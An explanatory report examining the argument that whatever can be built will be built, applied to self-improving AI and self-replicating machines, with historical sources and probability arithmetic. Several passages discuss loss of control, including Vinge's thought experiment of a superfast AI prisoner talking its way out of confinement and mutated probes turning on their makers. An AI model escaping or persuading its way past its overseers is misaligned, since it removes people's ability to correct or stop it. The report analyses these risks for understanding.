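# "If it can be built, someone will build it": the argument, its record, and what it shows about losing control of self-improving and self-replicating machines

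## What the argument says and who has made it

"If it can be built, someone will build it" is an argument about why people make dangerous technologies even when many of them would rather not. It has three premises. First, the technology is feasible, meaning that nature allows it and people can find out how to make it. Second, whoever builds it gains money, military strength, prestige or knowledge. Third, there are many possible builders, and nobody can stop them all. The conclusion is that one of them will build it, whatever the others decide. Below, this is called the someone-will-build-it argument, or "the argument" for short.

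In this report, a capable actor is a person, company or state with the knowledge, money and materials to build the thing in question. Restraint means that a capable actor who could gain by building it does not build it, or builds it later or in a safer form. The argument amounts to a prediction that restraint will fail in at least one case, which is enough for the thing to be built.

The argument differs from technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that human choice hardly alters its course. Here, people choose to build because they expect to gain, and often because they expect a rival to build if they don't. That makes the argument easier to test than determinism, since it should fail wherever the reward disappears, few actors are able to build the technology, or somebody acquires the power to stop them.

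Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have applied the argument to machines that copy or improve themselves. A single builder matters more here than with most inventions. Unlike a bomb, these machines can multiply or design their own successors, so one builder who releases one may decide the outcome for everyone.

### Copying and improving

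A self-replicating machine is a machine, organism or program that makes working copies of itself, which can make further copies. Bacteria are one example. Self-replicating machines are both dangerous and appealing because their numbers can keep doubling. If one machine and all its descendants each make a copy every day, there will be more than a billion machines after thirty days, if the materials last.

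For a long time it was unclear whether a built machine could do this even in principle. A factory seems to need to be more complicated than its product, because it must hold the plan for the product as well as the tools to carry the plan out. A plan for the whole factory would then have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann found the way out in lectures of the late 1940s. His automaton has four parts:

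- a constructor, which reads a coded description and builds whatever the description specifies;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a control, which runs the constructor, then the copier, then places the new copy of the description inside the new machine and releases it;
- a stored description of the constructor, the copier and the control.

The description does not include itself. The machine avoids an endless regress of descriptions within descriptions by using it twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a text to copy. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, which biologists worked out only in the following decades. Von Neumann also saw that a change in the description would pass to the offspring. If someone adds the plan of an extra device, every descendant carries the device, and a random error that does not break the machine can also be inherited.

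All this was theoretical, and it bears only on whether such a machine is feasible, not on whether anyone would profit from it. Von Neumann kept returning to the idea. According to Clay Blair's 1957 *Life* article on his death, excerpted on the Wikiquote page *John von Neumann*, he reasoned in his last months that a machine might one day perform most functions of the brain and also reproduce itself.

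I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, brought self-improvement into the discussion in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which is then better at building AI. It is called "full" when people no longer direct it.

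Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention man need ever make. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the line usually drop its ending, which makes the promise conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good also thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, doubling the money would produce an ultraintelligent one. If so, nobody would stop at the machine of ordinary intelligence.

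### Why a ban would fail

Von Neumann (1955) gave an early and unusually careful statement of the argument in *Can we survive technology?*, published in *Fortune* magazine in June 1955, when he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote that the earth had become too small and too badly organised for the technology people were developing. He called the obvious remedy, forbidding the worst inventions, a "pseudosolution".

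He gave several reasons. The sciences are so closely connected that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would prevent a given invention. Useful and harmful techniques are also closely related. Governments that tried to separate military science from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. Because the harmful techniques have military uses, breaking a ban brings an advantage, which von Neumann called "a competitive premium on infringement." A ban would therefore have to hold worldwide, but an authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere could exist only if nations had already settled the disputes that made the ban necessary.

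That last chain of reasoning is the someone-will-build-it argument in nearly its modern form, but von Neumann thought the most important reason was cultural. In his view, prohibiting invention ran against "the whole ethos of the industrial age," and he could imagine people accepting it only after the disasters they feared had already happened. The distinction matters for anyone who cites him, because a claim about what one civilisation will tolerate could stop being true for different reasons than a claim about what rivalry forces people to do.

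The essay doesn't mention self-reproducing machines, although von Neumann had invented the theory of them. His examples were nuclear energy, automation and control of the climate. Computers did spread into planning and industry as he expected, but energy did not become free like "the unmetered air" within a few decades. Large-scale intervention in the climate did not arrive on that schedule either, although he judged that it would cost no more than building a railway system had. It is debatable which step of the argument failed in the climate case, because von Neumann named predicting side effects as the main difficulty, and ignorance may have prevented intervention as much as restraint did.

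Nearly four decades later, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the argument its bluntest wording at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress would be too fast for human models of the future to hold. Vinge called this point the Singularity and wrote, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought the work would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Because advances in automation bring economic, military and even artistic advantages, he argued, forbidding them by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

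Von Neumann had claimed that a ban must be worldwide to work. Vinge made the stronger claim that a ban changes only who wins. That is true only if the actors who carry on are about as capable as those who stop and have not been relying on the others' discoveries. Vinge did not argue for either condition, and the only prohibitions he mentioned come from fiction. He was more careful about feasibility. He acknowledged that the Singularity might never come if brains turned out to compute far more than most experts believed, or if the philosophers who doubted machine minds were right.

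Vinge also made a second, less noticed argument from competition, about how people would build superhuman machines as well as whether they would. He expected that strict rules built into such a machine to keep it safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so human competitors would prefer the dangerous kind.

The forecasters have done less well on dates. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

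Good, who thought of the intelligence explosion, had changed his mind by then. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wanted the machine for the help it would give, and competition played no part in the claim. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and his assistant later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good suspected that the word "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he added that we are lemmings. He gave no reasoning there beyond "international competition", and he did not separate the claim that people will build the machines from the claim that the machines will take over.

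### Accepting the premises and refusing the conclusion

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, agreed with most of this but drew the opposite lesson. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000), published in *Wired* magazine, explains why he thought genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules) were worse than the weapons of the twentieth century. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, whereas one robot can become many. Few could build nuclear weapons because they required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would require mostly knowledge, which is easy to copy, so small groups or even individuals would be able to use them. Joy added that companies were pursuing these technologies for profit, under competitive pressure, with no clear line between civilian and military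 work.

Joy added momentum, a cause that the three steps leave out. The physicists at Los Alamos had begun work on the atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one, but they kept working after Germany surrendered. Joy thought they continued mostly because of momentum, since the first test was almost ready. If he was right, a project can continue after the rival that prompted it is gone.

His answer was relinquishment, his term for holding back the most dangerous technologies by leaving some lines of research alone. As a precedent, he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. By his account, the government saw that such weapons take enormous effort to create but little to duplicate, so its own programme would end up arming its enemies. This precedent is a reply to the second step of the argument, the one about reward, because a capable actor considered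 what building would bring and concluded that it was better off without it.

One case is weak support for a policy covering whole branches of industry, and Joy acknowledged the difficulties. Inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale. Companies would resist exposing their secrets, citizens would lose some privacy, and scientists would have to be willing to report on one another. He thought the problem was hard but solvable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, disagreed within the year. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

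### Versions without a rival

Some versions of the argument leave out competition. The best known is "Gabor's law", named after Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) gives it as the rule that everything technologically possible ends up being realised. The paper cites a 1972 work by Urban for the law, not Gabor himself, so it is safer to treat it as a slogan than as Gabor's considered view. This version is close to technological determinism, and it is nearly impossible to refute because anything not yet built might still be built later.

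The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is more guarded. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, it holds that people will eventually obtain all the technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological effort does not cease. If humanity died out or gave up research for good, the conjecture would still be true even though the remaining technologies would never be built. It does rule out research continuing indefinitely without ever producing some important, feasible technology.

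The conjecture says that a technology will arrive "eventually", which can mean a very long time. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom asks people who doubt that some technology will arrive whether they doubt its feasibility or only the timescale, and suggests trying fifty years, two hundred, or ten thousand. This is a good question for sceptics, but it also shows that the conjecture is of little use to someone deciding what to permit this decade, who would count a delay of two centuries as a complete success.

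Bostrom also discusses rivalry elsewhere in that essay. He says that when one country stopped its own growth in the past, others kept growing until they could invade it or force it to reform. His exception is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agent at the top, which has no outside competitor and could hold back a technology if it chose. Von Neumann thought a ban would need much the same authority, and he did not expect to see it.

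### Forecast, excuse and warning

People use the sentence "someone will build it" to do three different jobs, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

As a forecast, the argument is a claim about the world that evidence can support or undermine. Vinge made it about superhuman intelligence, and Bostrom's conjecture applies it to technology in general. The forecast does not by itself imply anything about what people ought to do.

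The argument becomes an excuse when it takes the form "someone will build it, so I may." El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list this among the motives for developing artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any cognitive task a human can. Developers believe that if they hold back, "a less scrupulous competitor will" go ahead: if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped, OpenAI or Meta would continue, and if the United States slowed down, China would not. Even if the forecast is correct, a builder using this excuse would also have to show that joining in does not bring the date forward or spur the others on, and that it is more scrupulous than its competitors, which each of them is likely to believe of itself. If each capable actor builds because it expects the rest to build, their shared belief helps make the forecast come true.

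People who use the argument as a warning conclude either that we must prepare for the machine or that we must forbid it. Preparing makes sense even if the machine is certain to come. Von Neumann, who wrote that "for progress there is no cure," recommended new political forms and patient day-to-day judgement. Vinge wrote of inevitability but thought people were free to set the initial conditions. Forbidding the machine makes sense only if its arrival is less than certain, or if delay is worth having for its own sake. Nobody can consistently call a machine inevitable and demand its permanent prohibition. Joy avoided this contradiction because he did not believe we had already gone too far to alter course.

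People lose control of a machine when they can no longer correct, stop or contain it and its actions matter to them. Predictions of loss of control start from the forecast that some builder, perhaps the least careful, will make a machine that copies or improves itself, however many others hold back. They also need a separate premise, that such a machine would escape its builder. Vinge argued for this premise with a thought experiment about a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and talks its way out.

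## Strong and weak forms of the argument, with the arithmetic

The forecast that someone will build a machine has strong and weak forms, and its defenders often argue for a weak form and then rely on a strong one. In the sweeping form, everything possible gets built. In the undated form, everything both possible and profitable eventually gets built. In the dated form, one of a few named actors will build a particular machine within a stated number of years, unless a named obstacle prevents it.

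The sweeping form is Gabor's law taken literally, and it is false. An unbuilt machine doesn't disprove it, since someone may still build that machine, but the number of possible things does. A thousand-byte computer file can take about 10^2408 different forms, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so people will never make more than a tiny fraction of even these small files. A defender will reply that the law was only ever about things worth making, but that replaces the sweeping form with the undated one.

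*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, is a careful example of the undated form. The group argues that human brains prove nature allows human-level intelligence, and that nothing suggests brains are near the limit. It admits that people can't make everything nature allows. Nobody could reproduce the exact movements of the water at Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes, for example, even though they happened. But the group sees no such difficulty with minds. Machines that did most human work better or more cheaply would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, and their makers would probably keep a substantial part of that value. The group concludes that someone will very likely create them "at some point".

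AI Impacts calls the step about incentives relatively uncertain, because social or legal consequences could cancel the gains. A bigger weakness is that the argument gives no date, and neither does Bostrom's completion conjecture. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) objects that "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, over which almost anything will happen. People then go from "this will happen eventually" to "so we may as well do it now", which is like reasoning that because we will all die eventually, we may as well die today. Borretti suggests saying "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years.

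That repair leads to the dated form. An example is the claim that within five years one of four named companies will build a machine able to do the work of the company's researchers, unless governments cut off the supply of chips. This form is much narrower than the others and is by far the strongest argument. It can turn out wrong on a known date, facts about the four companies count as evidence for or against it, and anyone who wants to prevent the outcome can see where to intervene.

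The weak form also does not require certainty. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish "strong transformationalists", who think AI is bound to transform society, from weak ones, who think it likely. They give Bostrom as an example of the weak kind because he makes the outcome conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible. Strong transformationalists must show with absolute certainty that machine intelligence is feasible, that history will keep to its long-run pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. An argument about the next ten years does not have to meet that standard.

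### How many builders, and for how long

Much of the argument's force comes from the word "someone". Suppose that each of n capable actors has the same chance, h, of building the machine in any given year, provided it hasn't built it already. Statisticians call h a hazard rate. One actor gets through one year without building with probability 1 − h. If the actors decide independently, these probabilities multiply, once for every actor and every year, so the chance that nobody builds in t years is (1 − h)^(nt). The chance that someone does is what remains:

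1 − (1 − h)^(nt)

The inputs that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real machine. An actor with a hazard rate of 1% a year has a 26% chance of building within thirty years. With twenty such actors, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one builds. The argument is most persuasive in this form, because none of the twenty has to be reckless and each is more likely than not to hold back for the whole thirty years.

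With three actors, the chance that at least one builds the machine falls to about 60%. The number of actors affects the likely date even more. Twenty actors reach an even chance of building it after about three and a half years, while three actors take twenty-three years. Keeping the number of capable actors small can therefore delay the machine by decades, even if someone eventually builds it.

Borretti thinks very few actors are capable of building superintelligent AI. Borretti counts, in effect, two frontier companies, both in the same city, and says so few people can advance the work that they keep moving from one company to another. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" Borretti asks. That is a fair question for anyone who imagines thousands of possible builders. But counting only today's leaders is wrong for a thirty-year forecast, because a company or country that is a few years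 behind now may be capable in a few years.

Falling costs increase the number of capable actors. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made this point about AI in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Some of the basic ideas behind neural networks came long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it is cheap enough, Dafoe argued, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody is likely to find the breakthrough soon. If the number of capable actors starts at three and doubles every five years, the chance that someone builds the technology within twenty years is 96%, compared with 45% if the number stays at three.

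Other changes to the assumptions lower the figure. The formula treats the actors as independent, but real builders face the same physics and share many suppliers and some fears. If there is a 30% chance that one barrier stops them all, perhaps because the machine is impossible or because governments enforce a treaty, the 99.8% falls to about 70%, and a thousand more builders wouldn't raise it above 70%. Anyone who is 99% sure that the machine will arrive must be at least 99% sure that no such barrier exists.

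The hazard rate may also fall over time, as cheap approaches fail, laws tighten or people lose interest. Suppose the total hazard starts at 0.2 a year (twenty actors at 1% each) and halves every two years. Over the whole future, it adds up to 0.2 × 2 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.58. The chance that anyone ever builds the machine is then 1 − e^(−0.58), or only about 44%.

This is a problem for the undated form, which rests on an unstated assumption that the hazard stays above some floor. If it does, even a small hazard makes it almost certain that someone will eventually build the machine. One chance in a thousand per year comes to 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. If the hazard falls instead, the probability can stay well short of certainty even over unlimited time, but only if the fall is quick. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity may be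 halving about every thirteen years, as new ideas become harder to find. If the hazard halved only that often, the starting hazard from the previous paragraph would still give a probability of about 98%.

### When every builder means well

The argument normally assumes that someone will build the machine because they expect to gain from it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that a harmful step can be nearly certain even when nobody stands to gain and every actor cares only about the common good.

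The unilateralist's curse can arise when several actors can each take a step alone. Each actor estimates, with some error, how good or bad the step would be for everyone. If the step is in fact harmful, it can still happen if just one actor wrongly thinks it beneficial. The more actors there are, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the true value. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the value of the prize.

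Let the true value of the step be −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero, which takes an error of more than one standard deviation on the optimistic side. That happens 16% of the time. All five of a group of five hold back with probability 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or 42%, so at least one proceeds 58% of the time. With twenty actors it is 97%. The same model gives these figures for milder and graver harms:

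| True value of the step | One actor proceeds | At least one of five | At least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |

The danger is greatest where the harm is real but open to dispute. Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of a self-replicating organism, the rabbit. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

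This result also depends on the actors' errors being independent. If all twenty rely on the same flawed study and make the same error, they go wrong together 16% of the time, as often as one actor would. The model also assumes that the actors are naive, meaning that none of them allows for the chance that its own judgment is the outlier. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people in informal discussion treat the curse as a flaw of agents in general.

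Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor who could take such a step alone should reduce their willingness to do so enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to comply.

- The actors can pool their data and reasoning. This is slow, some disagreements survive it, and where the information is itself dangerous, sharing it may be the harmful step.
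- Each actor can allow for the curse privately, as a careful bidder shades a bid. It supposes that it is the most optimistic of the group and asks what the step would be worth in that case. In one worked example, each of two actors should proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1.
- The actors can keep their own opinions but defer in what they do. They might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go if they can't communicate. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar, which settled guidelines in February 1975.

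A rule that the tallest actor decides would remove the bias, but hardly anyone would accept it. More realistic rules have gaps. If each country defers to its own laws, the most optimistic country decides. A vote among those able to act leaves out everyone who thought the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability. This matters for a machine that takes years of preparation, because by the end most of the people able to build it will have wanted to.

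Bostrom and colleagues discuss at length the objection that much progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access presumably thought a leak would do no good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful defiance may be easier to remember than failed defiance, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another critical essay, observes that people invoke the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting.

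The principle of conformity has limited use for machines that promise money or power, because it is advice for actors who want what is best for everyone. A company that builds for profit, or a state that builds out of fear, has no reason to adjust its estimate. The model also applies in reverse to the usual remedy, a ban. If a treaty needs every signature, one government that underrates it can block it.

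### Competition as selection

Dafoe defends a limited form of technological determinism. He accepts that people make choices about technology, but thinks the larger pattern also needs explaining. Historians who study single inventions closely tend to dismiss the idea that technology has a direction of its own, because they see people arguing, choosing and running into dead ends. Dafoe compares these critics to scientists who study ripples made by wind and stones, and who scoff at a colleague for noticing that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. The colleague has found a real pattern without being able to explain how the Moon causes it.

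His own explanation is selection. Any group may ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and gains wealth or military strength, the rest must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to those who have. He says technology only opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe's main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the craft was forgotten. This lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships to open Japan to trade, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and promised to come back with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a government determined to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe gives a milder example from Britain, where local power stations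 suited a preference for local democracy until the costs became excessive around the Second World War and the country moved towards a national grid.

The mechanism requires several conditions together. The technology must give a real advantage over other groups, and at least one group must adopt it. That group must be able to reach the others and willing to put pressure on them, and the others must not be protected by the sea, an ally or an enforceable agreement. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a lot and that the world's cultures have become more alike, both of which weaken the selection. He adds that the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments, and that people act on such fears before any war comes, much as engineers use a wind tunnel to avoid crashing real planes.

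Japan supports the argument only in the form that sets no date, because restraint lasted two centuries there. The interviewer Rob Wiblin noted, though, that only an island could have managed that. Perry's cannon also existed before Japan had to respond to them. Selection explains why a technology spreads once somebody has it, but not why anyone builds it first. To explain that, the argument has to assume that the first builder acts because it expects a rival to build.

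Machines that might escape control raise a further difficulty, because selection favours whatever helped the survivors of earlier contests. A machine that turned on its builder would give no lasting advantage, and if it ruined everyone, there would be no survivors to learn from the mistake. Dafoe's scheme allows for this because it places environmental limits above military and economic competition. A civilisation can beat all its rivals and still fail to sustain itself. Competitive pressure to build a machine is therefore poor evidence that the machine will benefit its builder.

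### A belief that helps to make itself true

Fisher and Severini think that talk of inevitability may help bring about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They trace this mechanism to Vinge's argument from competition.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025), O'Sullivan describes how the belief could become self-fulfilling. Investors put in money because AGI seems near. Researchers join the companies where they think the future is being made, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI research lose money and people, and what gets built comes to match the prediction. O'Sullivan also thinks the usual forecast of five to twenty years is convenient because it is close enough to justify huge investment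 now and far enough off to postpone accountability.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looked for this rhetoric in two essays from the autumn of 2024, by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. Altman's is confident prophecy in about a thousand words, while Amodei's is qualified detail in about ten thousand. Barkett finds that both present AGI as the next stage of history and the writer's own firm as indispensable to it. Neither essay mentions a slower or differently governed future, even to argue against it. Because two competitors had good reason to sound different, Barkett takes the likeness as a sign that their shared position in the industry shapes what they write.

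That is thin evidence for the larger claim. A close reading of two essays can show what the writers did but, as Barkett acknowledges, not whether they persuaded anyone. O'Sullivan's account of money, talent and delayed laws is plausible, but it is an essayist's account and doesn't separate the effect of the belief from the effect of machines that were visibly improving.

A belief can also be both self-reinforcing and correct. When depositors expect a bank to fail and rush to withdraw their money, the bank fails, as they expected. In the formula, the objection gives a reason why h is high, so it doesn't show that h is low. Dafoe gives a similar answer to people who say that talk of inevitability takes away citizens' agency. He says that those who want to change history need to know accurately where their efforts will meet equal resistance, so that they can direct them elsewhere.

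Still, the objection does show that h isn't fixed. If h depends on what builders expect of one another, an agreement they all believed in would lower it. How far depends on why they are building. An actor that builds only because it fears a rival would no longer have a reason to build, but one that builds because the machine could do most human work more cheaply, as in the AI Impacts version, would still have a reason even if every rival stopped.

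Borretti disputes both motives, arguing that people would lose control of superintelligent machines and so would not get the wealth from them, and that China has as much interest as the West in avoiding that loss of control. Borretti may well be right about where everyone's interests lie. But builders would hold back only if they saw the danger as Borretti does, and when any one of them can act alone, the least convinced builder determines whether the machines get built.

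### "If I don't, someone else will"

Individuals also use the same forecast as an excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considered a scientist who justifies taking a job developing chemical weapons by saying that somebody else would otherwise take it. Glover observed that most of us are disinclined to take this argument seriously, but that anyone who thinks moral decisions should depend mainly on their consequences will find it very hard to answer.

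Suppose first that an equally skilled replacement would certainly take the job and start on the same day. Refusing then makes no difference to the weapon. Someone who judges acts only by their results has to accept that the scientist does no harm by taking the job, unless refusing would have other effects. People who think some work is wrong whoever does it can still reject the excuse. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, objects that the reasoning has no moral limit, because it could justify taking a job with the Nazis in order to do it badly.

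An actor who withdraws is seldom certain to be replaced, and the effect of withdrawing depends on how many others remain. If one of twenty actors, each with a 1% chance of building per year, withdraws and isn't replaced, the chance that someone builds within thirty years falls from 99.8% to 99.7%, and the date when that chance reaches 50% moves back by about two months. If one of three withdraws, the thirty-year chance falls from 60% to 45%, and the 50% date moves back by more than eleven years. The excuse that someone else would build it anyway is therefore nearly true when there are many actors but badly false when there are few. A company that tells investors hardly anyone else could do its work can't credibly use this excuse with its critics.

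A new actor can also make the others hurry. Suppose two actors each have a 1% chance per year of building the machine, and a third actor's arrival alarms them into working faster, so that all three have a 1.5% chance. The chance that someone builds it within thirty years rises from 45% to 74%, an increase of 29 percentage points. The increase would be only about half as large if all three worked at the original 1% pace.

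When an employee refuses a job, the effects extend beyond the person who takes it instead. Todd (2012), in a thesis on ethical careers, criticised the simple comparison between a person and their replacement because it leaves out the rest of a chain of replacements. The engineer who takes the job you refused leaves another job empty, somebody else fills that one, and so on. Counting every move can make a refusal matter more or less than it first seemed, depending on what the people along the chain would otherwise have been doing.

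Employees can also say that their share of a large project is too small to matter. Glover answered this argument with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of a hundred bowls, so that no bandit noticeably harms any one villager. The villagers go just as hungry. Under Glover's "principle of divisibility", each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even if no victim could detect that share.

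Glover also asked what would happen if people generally accepted the no-difference argument. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, describes the worry that they would use it to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. By contrast, Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". This applies even to a refuser who is certain to be replaced. If builders go ahead partly because they expect everyone else to, a refusal that others hear about weakens that expectation, and it may lower their hazard rates by more than the refuser's departure does.

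## Self-replicating space probes and molecular assemblers

When many builders can each act alone, restraint works only if almost all of them hold back. In 1980 the American physicist Frank Tipler used this point to argue that ours is the only technological civilisation in the galaxy. If there were others, he reasoned, at least one would long ago have built a space probe that copies itself, and the probe's descendants would be here. Six years later the American engineer Eric Drexler described a self-replicating machine too small to see, and people began to worry about what would happen if one got loose on Earth. Nobody has built either machine, and the reasons affect how much trust to place in the argument that someone will build whatever can be built.

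### Tipler's probe

Tipler was trying to solve a puzzle that dates to 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one should produce many civilisations, yet we see none. In 1975 Michael Hart started from the fact that no extraterrestrials are on Earth now. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) lists the explanations he considered: they can't travel between stars, they choose not to, they haven't had time to get here, or they came and left.

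Tipler added self-replication, which makes the journey cheap, but he wasn't the first to think of it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, credits Freitas himself with the first quantitative engineering analysis of such a probe, in 1979–80, and says people often wrongly name Tipler as the originator.

In Tipler's scheme, a civilisation sends a probe of about 1,000 tons to a nearby star. The probe stops in the outer part of the system, mines asteroids and comets, and builds copies of itself, which leave for other stars. The civilisation pays only for the first few probes, and the rest follow "with no further expense to the original species," as Tipler wrote in a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams (2026), a website about interstellar flight. If every probe makes two copies, the thirty-seventh generation alone has more than a hundred billion probes,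 roughly one for each star in the galaxy. The time needed to fill the galaxy therefore depends mostly on how fast the probes travel.

Tipler put that time at about 300 million years, the time a probe takes to cross 100,000 light years at 100 kilometres per second. In a later reply to critics he assumed only 30 kilometres per second, which makes a straight crossing take about a billion years. The difference hardly affects his argument, because the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. He estimated that about ten billion stars were old enough for intelligence to have evolved and probes to have spread. Since no probes had arrived, he concluded that the chance of any one such star producing a civilisation that communicates by probe was at most about one in ten billion.

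Tipler reversed the usual argument that someone will build a machine because many actors are able to. He inferred a lack of capable civilisations from the absence of probes. His conclusion can be no stronger than his confidence that a capable civilisation would build one.

### Who would pay for it

In March 1982 *Physics Today* printed replies to Tipler under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. Frank Drake, who had run the first modern search for alien radio signals, thought the basic weakness in Tipler's argument was "the readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable." Drake doubted that anyone would pay for a mission that might achieve something in 100,000 years. Getting results within about a century would require a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and he estimated that launching one would take as much energy as the United States produced in a hundred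 years.

Tipler replied that his probe was slow and would cost between $3 billion and $30 billion, assuming that fuel made up most of the cost and was as cheap as petrol. He admitted that a fast probe would cost about $100 trillion at current fuel prices, but argued that the price would fall a thousandfold if raw materials kept getting cheaper relative to wages for another four centuries, as they had for the previous two. His forecast relies heavily on a single economic trend.

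Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher at MIT, argued in the same issue that even the cheap version would be hard to fund. People struggle to raise $30 billion for projects that pay off in ten or twenty years, and a probe travelling at 30 kilometres per second would need more than 40,000 years to reach even the nearest star. Gerver could easily believe that the chance of a species paying for this was below one in ten billion, in which case every habitable planet in the galaxy could have intelligent life and we would still see no probes. The argument that someone will build whatever can be built assumes that the builder gains from it. Self-replication lowers the cost of exploring the galaxy, but the builder would still die long before the first result arrived.

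In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, tries to supply better motives. He points out that a very old species must eventually leave its dying star. He also thinks that civilisations ignorant of one another's intentions would send probes as scouts, for defence. This second motive is the familiar one of rivalry. It may be right, but Drake's remark that we know too little for "any hard theorizing" about alien societies applies to Ellery as much as to Tipler.

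### Whether everyone would refrain

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman gave the best-known reply in 1983. They accepted that self-replicating probes might be possible but thought any civilisation wise enough to build them would see the danger and decline. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports their calculation that unchecked doubling could turn the whole mass of the galaxy into probes within two million years. At Tipler's slower speed, a probe would travel only 200 light years in that time, so the calculation must assume far faster ships or ignore travel. Their fear, which doesn't depend on the timescale, was that a mutated probe might destroy its makers' home world or escape every limit on its reproduction, according to *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

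The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had made much the same case in *Physics Today*. Cosmic rays would alter the probes' instructions over thousands of years, and the altered machines might compete with their makers for raw materials or return to attack them. Benford thought a society able to plan a thousand-year project would surely foresee this. It might still send probes, but would keep them within a few hundred parsecs (about a thousand light years) of home.

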